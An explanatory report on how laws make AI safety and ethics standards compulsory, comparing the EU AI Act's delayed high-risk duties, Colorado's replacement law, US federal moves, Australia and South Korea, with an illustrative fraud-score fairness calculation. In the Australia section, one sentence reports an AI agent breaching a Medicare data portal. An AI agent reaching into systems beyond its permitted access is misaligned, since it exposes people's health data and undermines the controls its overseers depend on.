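# Compulsory AI safety and ethics standards in public services, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and finance

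## What a safety standard is and how law makes one compulsory

A safety standard for artificial intelligence is a written, agreed specification of how to build, test or run an AI system, or how to run the organisation behind it. National agencies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and many governments have written them. Most are voluntary, so a bank or a police force can follow one in full, in part or not at all without penalty. A mandate, by contrast, is a legal duty to meet a standard or carry out a practice, backed by a penalty or loss of permission.

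Arguments for mandates are strongest in public services, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and finance, where a faulty system can deprive people of income, electricity, liberty or a mortgage. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the EU law of that name, gives another reason that is specific to AI. Often nobody can find out why an AI system made a particular decision, so it is hard to tell whether, say, an applicant for a public benefit was treated unfairly.

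### Technical, management-system and ethical standards

Technical standards cover measurable properties of the system itself, such as accuracy or robustness (how well it performs when its inputs are noisy, unusual or hostile). A technical standard for face matching might specify a set of test photographs, a way of counting false matches and a maximum error rate. A laboratory can then run the test and report the system's error rate.

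Management-system standards concern the organisation. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to manage its AI through policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments, internal checks and a routine for correcting the problems those checks find. An outside certifier can confirm that these are in place. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, covers similar topics more loosely, under the headings govern, map, measure and manage, and does not lead to certification. Neither document sets a maximum error rate, so a company could in principle follow both while running a mediocre face-matching system, provided it had recorded the weakness and decided how to handle it. Laws that take this approach, known as management-based regulation, require an organisation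 to plan for and document its own risks but do not prescribe a technique or a measured result.

Ethical standards cover how a system treats the people it affects, typically including fairness between groups, human oversight and the right to contest a decision. These standards are the hardest to turn into a pass-or-fail test. For example, it is much easier for an inspector to check that an appeals form exists than to check whether the people reading the appeals are willing to overrule the system.

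Real documents tend to mix the three. The *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, has ten "guardrails". One is technical and calls for tests against clearly defined acceptance criteria. Others call for an accountable owner, a risk-management process and records that a third party could inspect. Further guardrails cover human control, identifying bias, and a way for affected people to challenge outcomes. A law that made the whole document binding would create several different kinds of duty.

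### Which systems and which organisations

Lawmakers have mostly imposed such duties only on high-risk systems, meaning those whose use can seriously affect safety, rights or access to services. US federal policy calls these systems "high-impact". The label depends on how a system is used rather than on its underlying technology. The EU's AI Act sorts AI into four levels of risk, from prohibited practices down to minimal risk, and its *Annex III* lists high-risk uses in all four sectors.

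A benefits agency might use software to check sickness-benefit claims for signs of fraud and pass suspicious ones to a caseworker. In its worked examples, the European Commission classes this software as high-risk even though the caseworker makes the decision, because a flag exposes the claimant to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. An exception for narrow procedural tasks covers a tool that only translates the claimant's form.

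In finance, the usual example is a credit score, a number that represents a person's creditworthiness and is used in deciding whether to grant a loan or mortgage. *Annex III* exempts systems that detect financial fraud from its credit-scoring entry, so fraud-detection software can be high-risk in a benefits office but fall outside that entry in a bank.

The line is finest in critical infrastructure, where the Act covers only "safety components". The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists software that detects anomalies in an electricity grid as high-risk if it supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. It excludes software that forecasts demand, as well as an anomaly detector whose findings a human operator checks, which it says merely enriches the operator's decision. It is not obvious how a grid company would tell the two detectors apart. The European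 Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, was meant to help by tying a safety function to the system's intended purpose, which the provider determines. The provider therefore has some influence over whether the duties apply, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component regardless of what the provider claims in its sales material.

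The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives the example of a high-risk police system that identifies a burglary suspect from a security-camera image without the suspect's active involvement. The high-risk duties do not apply when an officer at the roadside uses similar technology to compare a driver's fingerprint with the one stored on the driver's own identity card, because this only confirms a claimed identity. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* explains that police uses get special attention because power is very unequal and an error may lead to surveillance, arrest or loss of liberty.

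Duties then fall on either the provider or the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. If a software firm sells a fraud score to a benefits agency, the firm is the provider and the agency is the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines providers to include public authorities, so an agency that commissions its own score and runs it under its own name is both. American statutes usually use "developer" where European law uses "provider". The split matters because the provider knows how the model was trained, while the deployer knows who the claimants are and what happens to them after the score flags them.

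Four duties recur in laws on high-risk systems:

- **Risk assessment** is the work of finding out, before use, whom a system could harm, how probable and how severe the harm would be, and what to do about it.
- **Testing** means running the system on data kept apart from its training data and comparing the results with criteria set in advance.
- **Audit** is an examination of the system or its records against stated criteria by someone other than the team that built it.
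- **Incident reporting** is the duty to tell an authority about a serious incident, which in the EU definition includes a death, serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights.

In EU law, a conformity assessment is the check that a system meets the legal requirements before it is sold or used. The provider or an outside body carries it out, depending on the system.

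### From guidance to fines

A law can use the same standard in half a dozen ways, some of which fall between voluntary and compulsory. The weaker ones are easy to mistake for mandates.

Pure guidance has the least force. The Australian standard was voluntary when it appeared, and any force it had came from the prospect of binding rules. The department told organisations that the standard set expectations for future legislation, and closely aligned nine of its ten guardrails with mandatory ones the government was then proposing.

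Guidance can still matter in court. Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, argues that NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are becoming "de facto legal requirements" in the United States through negligence law. A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and it is well established that American courts accept industry standards as evidence of what reasonable care is. But the two decisions Fryc quotes, which involve a school district and a cruise line, date from 2000 and 2012, long before either AI document existed, so they support a prediction about AI cases more than a finding. Following a standard does not guarantee protection from punitive damages either. Fryc lists cases in which manufacturers met industry standards but knew of a remaining danger or resisted a safer design.

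A disclosure duty goes one step further. California requires the largest AI developers to state publicly how they use standards, without requiring them to use any. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, in Public.Law's online copy, requires each of these developers to write and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A developer could presumably answer that it incorporates very little, but it must comply with its own framework, so whatever it promises there becomes binding. The duty applies only to developers with gross annual revenues above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary. A county welfare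 office that buys one of those models has no duty under this provision. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers to describe how they "handle" outside standards, Fryc notes.

Texas law offers companies some protection from liability instead of requiring them to follow a standard. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of practices, including developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A defendant has an affirmative defence, a ground for escaping liability, if it discovers its own violation through feedback from others, through testing, by following a state agency's guidelines or through an internal review. A defendant relying on an internal review must also "substantially" comply with the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI, a companion to its main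 framework, or with another recognised framework. A company that finds the violation through its own testing is protected even if it has never used NIST's documents. Fryc describes the defence as available to developers and deployers that comply with NIST's framework or a similar one, but the enacted wording is narrower, because compliance alone does not establish the defence.

Firms also face fairly little liability under the Texas law. The attorney general must give a violator 60 days to fix the violation before suing. After that, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers incurable, with up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues. A federally insured bank satisfies the discrimination ban by complying with banking law. The Texas defence therefore looks like a weak reason for a large firm to adopt a standard,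 though it may matter more to a small one.

Governments can also impose standards as customers. A procurement condition binds only suppliers that want the contract, but the state is often the main buyer in public services and policing, so such a condition can come close to a mandate. For example, under FedRAMP, the US government's authorisation programme for cloud services, vendors that want federal agencies as customers must meet security controls drawn from a NIST catalogue. The Australian standard includes procurement guidance to help deployers hold their AI suppliers to the guardrails by contract, but following the guidance is voluntary.

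The EU AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, and European standards bodies write the technical detail at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference of such a harmonised standard, the law presumes that a system following it meets the requirements it covers. This presumption of conformity doesn't extend to other requirements, so following a standard on record-keeping doesn't establish that a system is accurate enough. The standard is optional, but a provider that uses another method must demonstrate compliance without the presumption. Because following the standard is easier, most firms probably won't seriously consider anything else.

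This route is barely available so far. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines and only one published harmonised standard, with the rest still in development. The published standard covers quality management systems, so providers do not yet have an agreed European test of accuracy or robustness to follow.

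At the strong end, a statute orders the practice itself and fines those who fail to carry it out. The AI Act does this too, since its requirements for the uses listed in Annex III will be direct legal duties, enforced by fines, from December 2027. In the EU, a standard is a voluntary way of meeting a compulsory legal requirement, so people who talk of Europe's "mandatory standards" are confusing the two.

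Colorado came closer to making the standards themselves compulsory. As Fryc recounts, the state's original AI Act required deployers to run a risk-management programme in line with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework, though a state working group later proposed dropping the references. Montana has a narrower duty for critical infrastructure, where deployers must have a risk-management framework that "considers" outside standards, but they can still reject those standards.

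All these arrangements leave open who decides which standard counts. Most of the American bills that Fryc surveys refer to "recognized" frameworks or "best practices" without specifying which ones qualify, while one New York bill would let the state's attorney general name the qualifying documents. The Texas reference to the "most recent version" means that NIST, a federal agency with no power to regulate AI in Texas, can change the terms of a Texas legal defence by publishing a revision. Standards bodies write for people who follow their standards voluntarily, and they may write differently, or face different lobbying, once a fine depends on the wording.

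Making an existing standard compulsory will probably help some organisations more than others. A bank that already tests its credit model thoroughly may get little from a mandate except more paperwork. If a benefits agency bought a fraud score on the vendor's word, a mandate may be the only reason anyone tests it. Even then, the benefit depends largely on whether the law requires a test result or only a document describing the agency's approach to testing. A mandate also requires staff time and auditors' fees, can delay systems or prevent their introduction, and risks writing into law a test that will soon be outdated.

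## Why governments imposed, delayed and withdrew mandates

Since 2024 several governments have weighed these costs and benefits, and some have changed their plans. The European Union postponed its main duties on high-risk AI, Colorado replaced its law before it took effect, and Australia shelved one plan for binding rules and later announced another. South Korea put its law into force on schedule. The reasons lawmakers gave, and the groups that lobbied them, are fairly good evidence of which arguments persuade legislators.

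### The European Union

The EU passed its AI Act partly as an economic measure. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, notes that the Act's legal basis is Article 114 of the EU treaty, which covers measures to improve the single market. Its other stated aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act took 39 months from proposal to publication and entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties for Annex III uses were due to apply two years later.

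Companies were supposed to have harmonised standards to follow by then. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the two bodies missed that deadline and a revised one of August 2025.

The two sides of the later argument give different reasons for the standards being late. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper from a technology trade association, says that work on them could begin in earnest only after the Act was adopted, and that the law's novelty and complexity slowed it down. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), which a network of digital-rights groups published with dozens of other signatories, holds industry "mainly responsible" for the delay. The letter cites a lobbying watchdog's report on industry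 influence over the standards but gives no evidence that companies slowed them down. Both explanations could be partly right, since companies supply many of the experts who write standards.

Before the second deadline passed, some governments already wanted a pause. Poland raised the idea at a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June 2025, and the Czech Republic called for a pause of at least two years, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In early July more than 45 organisations, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year suspension, as Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral Ask EU to Delay Start of AI Act Rules* (2025) reported. Their main argument was competitiveness. In passages quoted by The Sun Malaysia, they warned that complex rules threatened both "European champions" and other industries' ability to use AI at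 the scale global competition requires.

The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said "there is no stop the clock", according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). The reason, according to the Commission's transcript, was that the deadlines were in the law. In September a Commission official, Yvo Volman, told members of the European Parliament that an "overall moratorium" was not on the table, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). Volman's wording, unlike Regnier's, left room for a partial delay. On 19 November the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties.

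Between the refusal and the proposal, the standards bodies missed their second deadline and the Commission asked the public for evidence. Niestadt reports that several business representatives wanted a later start, while non-governmental organisations and members of the public saw no need for one. Small firms mostly asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. The consultations also drew attention to the many member states that had not yet designated the authorities meant to enforce the Act, although DIGITALEUROPE notes that the deadline for doing so was August 2025.

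#### A fixed date or a moving one

The Commission first proposed a start date that depended on when standards or other compliance tools became available. The duties for Annex III uses would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed this, and by December 2027 at the latest. Those for AI in regulated products would have applied 12 months after the confirmation, and by August 2028 at the latest.

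Industry groups disagreed about whether the start date should depend on when the standards were ready. Niestadt records that SME United, which speaks for small businesses, wanted the date tied to standards and official guidance, and that two telecommunications associations wanted companies to have a full year after the standards were ready. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, preferred fixed dates, as did DIGITALEUROPE, which objected that a moving date would leave companies dependent on the Commission's assessment. The Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament both chose fixed dates. Fixed dates make planning easier, but the duties will now apply whether or not the standards exist.

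Two parliamentary committees backed the postponement and the other amendments by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The Official Journal of the European Union dates Parliament's position on the final law, Regulation 2026/1744, to 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision to 29 June. The European Parliament's timeline says the law was adopted on 29 May, but this looks like a mistake, because Parliament's resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), confirms the June vote. The regulation was signed on 8 July, appeared in the Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the original duties would have started.

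| Systems | Date in the 2024 Act | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

#### Systems already in use

Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that puts a credit-scoring model into service in November 2027 could therefore keep using it indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements. The provider could even keep selling the same model to other banks, because the regulation's recitals (its explanatory introduction) base the exemption on when the first unit of a type reached the market. The cut-off moved with the deadline, so the delay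 also exempts another 16 months' worth of new Annex III systems.

Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This deadline covers an old system used by a benefits agency or police force, but a bank or privately owned grid company may have no final date for bringing its old systems into compliance.

Much will depend on what counts as a significant change. A summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), describes the trigger as substantial modification, and DIGITALEUROPE wants that term defined so that limited updates do not count. Banks retrain credit models as borrowers and the economy change. If regular retraining does not count as a design change, an exempt model could stay in use for many years.

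#### The reasons for the delay

The recitals justify the delay mainly by a lack of preparation. They state that compliance had become more burdensome than expected because standards and national authorities were not ready in time, and that keeping the 2026 date risked increasing costs significantly. They also state that the amendments do not reduce the level of protection the Act seeks. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the final vote, emphasizes competitiveness more. It quotes a Cypriot minister who called the law a decisive step towards a more competitive Union, and traces the simplification campaign to reports by the former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta.

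The competitiveness argument alone had not persuaded the Commission in July 2025. The Commission gave way only after the second standards deadline had passed, which suggests that lack of preparation was the more persuasive argument. The preparation argument was also easier for people outside industry to accept. Niestadt notes that the EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim of fixing implementation problems, though they opposed some of the amendments. But the Commission might have found grounds for a delay anyway, because it was under strong pressure to simplify EU law generally and had put forward ten simplification packages since February 2025. It also expected the later dates to save businesses money.

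Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported in June that banks welcomed the delay but would still have to tell customers from August when a chatbot was answering them. The companies behind the July letter had asked for a two-year delay and a pause for general-purpose AI models. The EU gave them 16 months for Annex III uses and a year for AI in products, but no general pause for the models.

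#### Objections to the delay

Civil-society groups objected to both the delay and the way the EU adopted it. In an open letter of 15 April 2026, EDRi (2026) and about 40 other organisations complained that the Commission had produced no impact assessment and had not consulted the public adequately. According to Niestadt, the Commission replied that the amendments were "technical in nature". EU rules call for an assessment when a proposal is likely to have a major impact, and postponing a law's central duties by more than a year seems more than technical.

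The groups also argued that the delay would leave people exposed to harmful systems. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a summary of a joint analysis by several campaign groups, points out that authorities and companies already use AI in policing, public services and migration, where people will go without the Act's safeguards for as long as the delay lasts. It also warns that reopening a law before it applies sets a precedent, because powerful companies can treat the waiting period as a second chance to weaken it. The timing gives this some support, since companies asked for a pause a year before the high-risk duties were due and got much of what they wanted. But their lobbying may not have caused the delay, because the standards were in fact late.

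DIGITALEUROPE also disliked the process, for nearly the opposite reason. It wanted lawmakers to pass the delay separately and then take their time over deeper cuts to the Act. It argued that combining the two forced them to choose "urgency over quality". In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the result more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels only gave itself more time. Raposo thinks the underlying problem is overregulation, which the amendments left in place.

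Campaigners had more success with the content of the duties than with the dates. The Commission had proposed dropping the requirement for providers to register a system in the EU database if they judged it exempt from the high-risk rules. After protests from civil society, doctors and the data protection authorities, the Council and the Parliament kept the requirement but shortened the form. Providers no longer have to publish a summary of their grounds for the exemption or list the countries where they sell the system.

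EDRi also lost an argument over access to documents, which matters for policing. Equality bodies and other fundamental-rights authorities requesting documents under the AI Act must now go through the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, rather than ask a company or police force directly. According to the recitals, they keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

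The Council and the Parliament also added a ban to the same regulation on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission had not proposed the ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026. A majority that accepted a long delay for risk management was therefore willing to impose a new duty within months when the harm was specific and widely condemned.

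#### The standards after the delay

CEN and CENELEC have since finished only the standard on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the standard gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported in July that drafts of the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were out for public consultation, while those on bias and data quality had not yet reached that stage.

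DIGITALEUROPE says that companies need at least 12 months to build a standard into their products once the Journal has cited it. On that estimate, the remaining standards needed to be ready by the start of December 2026, but by late October the Journal had cited only the first. Companies will therefore probably be able to repeat in 2027 the argument that won the delay. Under the recitals, the Commission is to have standards, guidance and other support in place in good time, but they set no penalty if it fails.

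### Colorado

Colorado went further than the EU by removing some of the duties altogether. Governor Jared Polis signed the original act, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It covered AI used in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and essential government services. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or outcome resulting from the use of AI. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and complete impact assessments. The duties were due to start on 1 February 2026.

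In a letter accompanying the signed act, Governor Polis worried that complex compliance rules would hold back innovation, and objected that the act covered discriminatory results even if no one intended them. Polis asked legislators to revise it before it took effect and said that a national law would be better than separate state ones.

The legislature tried to do so at a special session in August 2025. Technology companies wanted lighter duties, while consumer advocates and unions wanted to keep people's protections. The two sides could not agree on who should be liable when a deployer uses a developer's system and it discriminates. Legislators then settled for a postponement to 30 June 2026.

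On 14 May 2026, about six weeks before that date, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the risk-management programmes and impact assessments, and instead requires organisations to give people notice, keep records, explain decisions and provide human review.

The new duties mostly help individuals. Someone who is refused a loan can learn why and ask a human to reconsider, which may well be more useful to that applicant than an impact assessment kept on file. But an individual applicant cannot see whether a model rejects one group far more often than another, and deployers had to look for such patterns in the impact assessment. Ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies, but usually after the harm has occurred. Colorado also gave up the risk-management programme's unusually direct link to written standards.

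This outcome freed businesses from the duties that required the most advance planning, while consumer groups kept rights that people can use themselves. The cost of compliance seems to have persuaded legislators to remove those duties, but they did not leave the matter to voluntary standards.

### The US federal government

Meanwhile, federal politicians were trying to stop state laws like Colorado's. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws in a large budget bill. Supporters of the ban argued that fifty different sets of rules would burden companies and help China catch up. State attorneys general from both parties and many child-safety groups opposed it because Congress had offered no federal protections in exchange. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

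President Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. In December 2025 he issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. In the order he also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered onerous, and he criticised Colorado's act by name, saying that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit gave Colorado's legislators another reason to reconsider the act.

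The order also asked officials to draft a national law that would override conflicting state laws but leave in place state rules on child safety and on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The administration thus left states more room to impose mandates on welfare offices and police departments than on private lenders.

The administration has so far relied on voluntary commitments from the largest developers. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 sets out such commitments between President Trump and AI companies. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

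These commitments resemble some of the duties in a mandate but carry no legal penalty. Because the deadlines are public, it is easier to notice when a company misses a deadline. The accord covers companies that build models or chips, but not the hospitals, utilities or police forces that use the models, even though such an organisation may be the only one that can tell how a model affects people there.

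### Australia

Australia has changed direction twice. In September 2024 the government published its voluntary standard and proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings. It argued that existing laws did not adequately address the distinctive risks of AI and that low public trust was holding back AI adoption. The proposal's main addition to the voluntary guardrails was conformity assessment, which would have required organisations to demonstrate compliance. The government asked whether to put the duties into existing laws, a framework law or a single AI act.

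A change of minister and advice from economists weakened Australia's plan for mandatory AI guardrails in 2025. Ed Husic, the minister who had proposed them, lost the post after the May election, though he continued to call for an AI act as a backbencher. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing the guardrails until reviews had shown where existing law fell short. It thought regulators could deal with most harms under existing laws, and that AI-specific rules should be a last resort. The government's National AI Plan, published in December, followed the commission's approach. It left out the mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute.

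In November 2026, the government announced binding rules and a regulator after all, following an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare data portal. The timing suggests that this one domestic incident changed its position more than two years of consultation had.

The 2024 guardrails would have covered developers of high-risk AI systems and the organisations that deploy them, including banks and public agencies. The rules announced in 2026 apply more to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, than to organisations that use AI in a particular sector. A much simpler model that produces biased credit scores could therefore remain outside the main duties. The official review was also more cautious than the announcement, as it recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory incident reporting.

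### South Korea

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. It supports research, data centres and small firms, and regulates "high-impact" AI in areas such as energy, drinking water, loan screening, public services and biometric analysis for criminal investigations. Companies that provide such systems must manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep records of what they have done. Combining regulation with industrial policy probably helped the law pass, because legislators who mainly wanted to promote the industry could vote for it too.

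The law is also fairly mild. Providers of high-impact systems need only make an effort to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, although public bodies are supposed to prefer products that have had such an assessment. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Korean start-ups still complained that they had too little time to prepare and that the definition of high-impact AI was vague. Civil-society groups complained that the law did too little for people affected by AI systems.

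In response to similar complaints about readiness, the EU postponed the start of its duties, while South Korea kept its start date but suspended the fines. The Korean approach lets officials and companies find out which duties are unclear before mistakes lead to fines, but it gives reluctant companies little reason to comply in the meantime.

### Persuasion and results

Arguments about readiness and cost were most effective against duties to plan and document, such as impact assessments and risk-management programmes. The harm these duties prevent is mostly invisible, but everyone who has to do the paperwork notices it. Lawmakers were more willing to impose duties after a harm that voters could easily picture, such as sexual deepfakes in Europe or the Medicare breach in Australia. Neither pattern depends much on whether a duty is effective. Governments' stated reasons can also differ from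 their real ones, particularly when an ally or a large employer is putting pressure on them.

None of these lawmakers had results from their own mandates to guide them. Colorado dropped its impact assessments before any deployer had to complete one, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties before they applied to any bank or police force. Their decisions are therefore very weak evidence of whether the duties would have prevented harm. South Korea's law has been in force for less than a year, with its fines suspended, which is too short a time to settle whether its duties prevent harm.

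## What compulsory risk assessment, testing and documentation require

Most of the duties that the EU postponed and Colorado dropped concern work an organisation must do before using a system. It has to find out whom the system could harm, test the system and record the results. The EU's AI Act, a White House memorandum for US federal agencies and a Canadian government directive all require versions of this work. They detail what an organisation must examine and record, but none sets a maximum error rate, so the organisation largely decides for itself whether a test result is good enough.

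The EU's list of duties is the longest, and it applies to Annex III uses from December 2027. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the wording after the July 2026 amendments. To illustrate these duties, suppose a software firm (the provider) sells a national benefits agency (the deployer) software that scores benefit claims for signs of fraud, and the agency's caseworkers investigate the claims it flags.

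### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

The firm first has to work out whether the strict duties apply. Annex III covers the fraud score, as the Commission's worked examples confirm.

Under Article 6, a provider can still claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect departures from past decision patterns without replacing or influencing a person's assessment, or prepare for an assessment. The last category is so broad that a firm could describe almost any score as preparation for a caseworker's decision. But the exemption never covers profiling, which EU data protection law defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or finances. A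 fraud score evaluates people in this way, so it is high-risk even if the firm considers the risk insignificant.

A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons before selling the system, register the system, and give those reasons to a national authority on request. It does not need approval. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) warned that this "filter" could become a loophole, and asked authorities to interpret it narrowly and monitor how providers use it. Nobody can yet know how often providers will abuse the exemption, because the duties they would be avoiding have not yet taken effect.

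For electricity, water and road traffic, classification depends on the term "safety component", which the European Union's Regulation 2026/1744 narrowed. The regulation ties the term to a system's intended purpose and excludes systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. This condition does not mention property, although the general definition does. A water company might therefore argue that software that only optimises its pumps' electricity use is excluded, even if a fault could burst a pipe, as long as nobody would be hurt.

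### Managing risk and setting a pass mark

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify the foreseeable risks of intended use and the risks of foreseeable misuse, estimate how serious they are, and add any risks that emerge after the sale. One risk of the fraud score is that an honest claimant loses income during an investigation. A foreseeable misuse is that the agency suspends payments automatically instead of sending flagged claims to caseworkers.

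The provider must then reduce these risks in a set order: first through the system's design, then through controls for risks the design cannot remove, and finally by giving the deployer information and, where appropriate, training. A provider that could feasibly have removed a bias from its model cannot just warn about it in the manual.

According to *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024), manufacturers usually estimate risk by placing each hazard on a grid, often three by three or five by five, with severity on one axis and likelihood on the other. A written policy determines which combinations are tolerable. This works fairly well for physical injuries, which range from temporary discomfort to death. It is much less clear how severe a month without benefits is, or how to compare discrimination with a loss of privacy. Pouget and Zuhdi found that existing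 risk-management standards, including NIST's framework, require organisations to set criteria for acceptable risk but give no meaningful guidance on how to do so.

Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The legal scholars Smuha and Yeung (2025) point out in their chapter *The European Union's AI Act* that this could mean two things. A provider might be free to ignore any risk it cannot reduce, or it might be forbidden to sell a system with an unacceptable risk of that kind. They think the Act's stated aims support the stricter reading, but the text allows either.

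Systems must be tested before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance. This stops the provider from choosing its thresholds after seeing the results. But the provider still chooses both the metrics and the thresholds, which only have to be appropriate to the system's purpose.

### Data

Under Article 10, training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The data must also suit the setting where the deployer will use the system, so a firm that trained its score on Danish claims could not assume the score was fit for use in Portugal. The provider must examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to correct them.

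The provider must also record its assumptions about what the data measure. Fraud records, for example, contain only the fraud that investigators found. If they checked ethnic-minority claimants more often, the records will exaggerate the difference in fraud rates between groups. The problem can grow after the sale if the system continues to learn, because its flags influence whom the agency investigates and so which cases it is trained on next. Article 15 requires providers to reduce such feedback loops as far as possible.

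To check for ethnic bias, a firm generally needs data on claimants' ethnicity, but EU privacy law tightly restricts the use of such data. Article 4a, which the 2026 regulation added, allows a provider to use them if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must restrict access to the data, may not pass them to others, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. The regulation also extended this permission to deployers, so the benefits agency can run its own test for bias, although Article 4a does not require it to.

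### The fraud score's test results

Suppose the firm tests its score on 20,000 past claims that it kept out of the training data. Investigators have already established which of these claims were fraudulent. The numbers are invented, but a real file could contain a similar table.

| Result | Majority claimants | Minority claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Claims tested | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 800 (5%) | 320 (8%) |
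| Honest claims wrongly flagged | 608 of 15,200 (4.0%) | 276 of 3,680 (7.5%) |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 240 of 800 (30%) | 64 of 320 (20%) |
| Flags that were correct | 560 of 1,168 (48%) | 256 of 532 (48%) |

The score classifies 94.1% of the claims correctly, but software that never flagged anyone would get 94.4% right because so few claims are fraudulent. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and makes the provider declare its accuracy figures in the instructions. If the provider declared only the 94.1%, the agency would learn almost nothing about how well the score detects fraud.

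Whether the score is fair depends on which row one uses to judge it. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, so a caseworker has no reason to trust flags on one group more than flags on the other. But an honest minority claimant is almost twice as likely as an honest majority claimant to be wrongly flagged.

Better engineering would not necessarily remove this conflict. Let p be the share of claims in a group that are fraudulent, d the share of those that the score detects, and c the share of flags that are correct. The share of honest claimants whom the score wrongly flags, f, is then:

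f = d × p/(1 − p) × (1 − c)/c

If c is the same in both groups, the group with more recorded fraud will have a higher f unless the score detects less of its fraud. If the score detected 70% of the fraud in both groups, it would wrongly flag about 6.6% of honest minority claimants, compared with 4% of honest majority claimants. The problem would disappear entirely only if the score never flagged an honest claimant.

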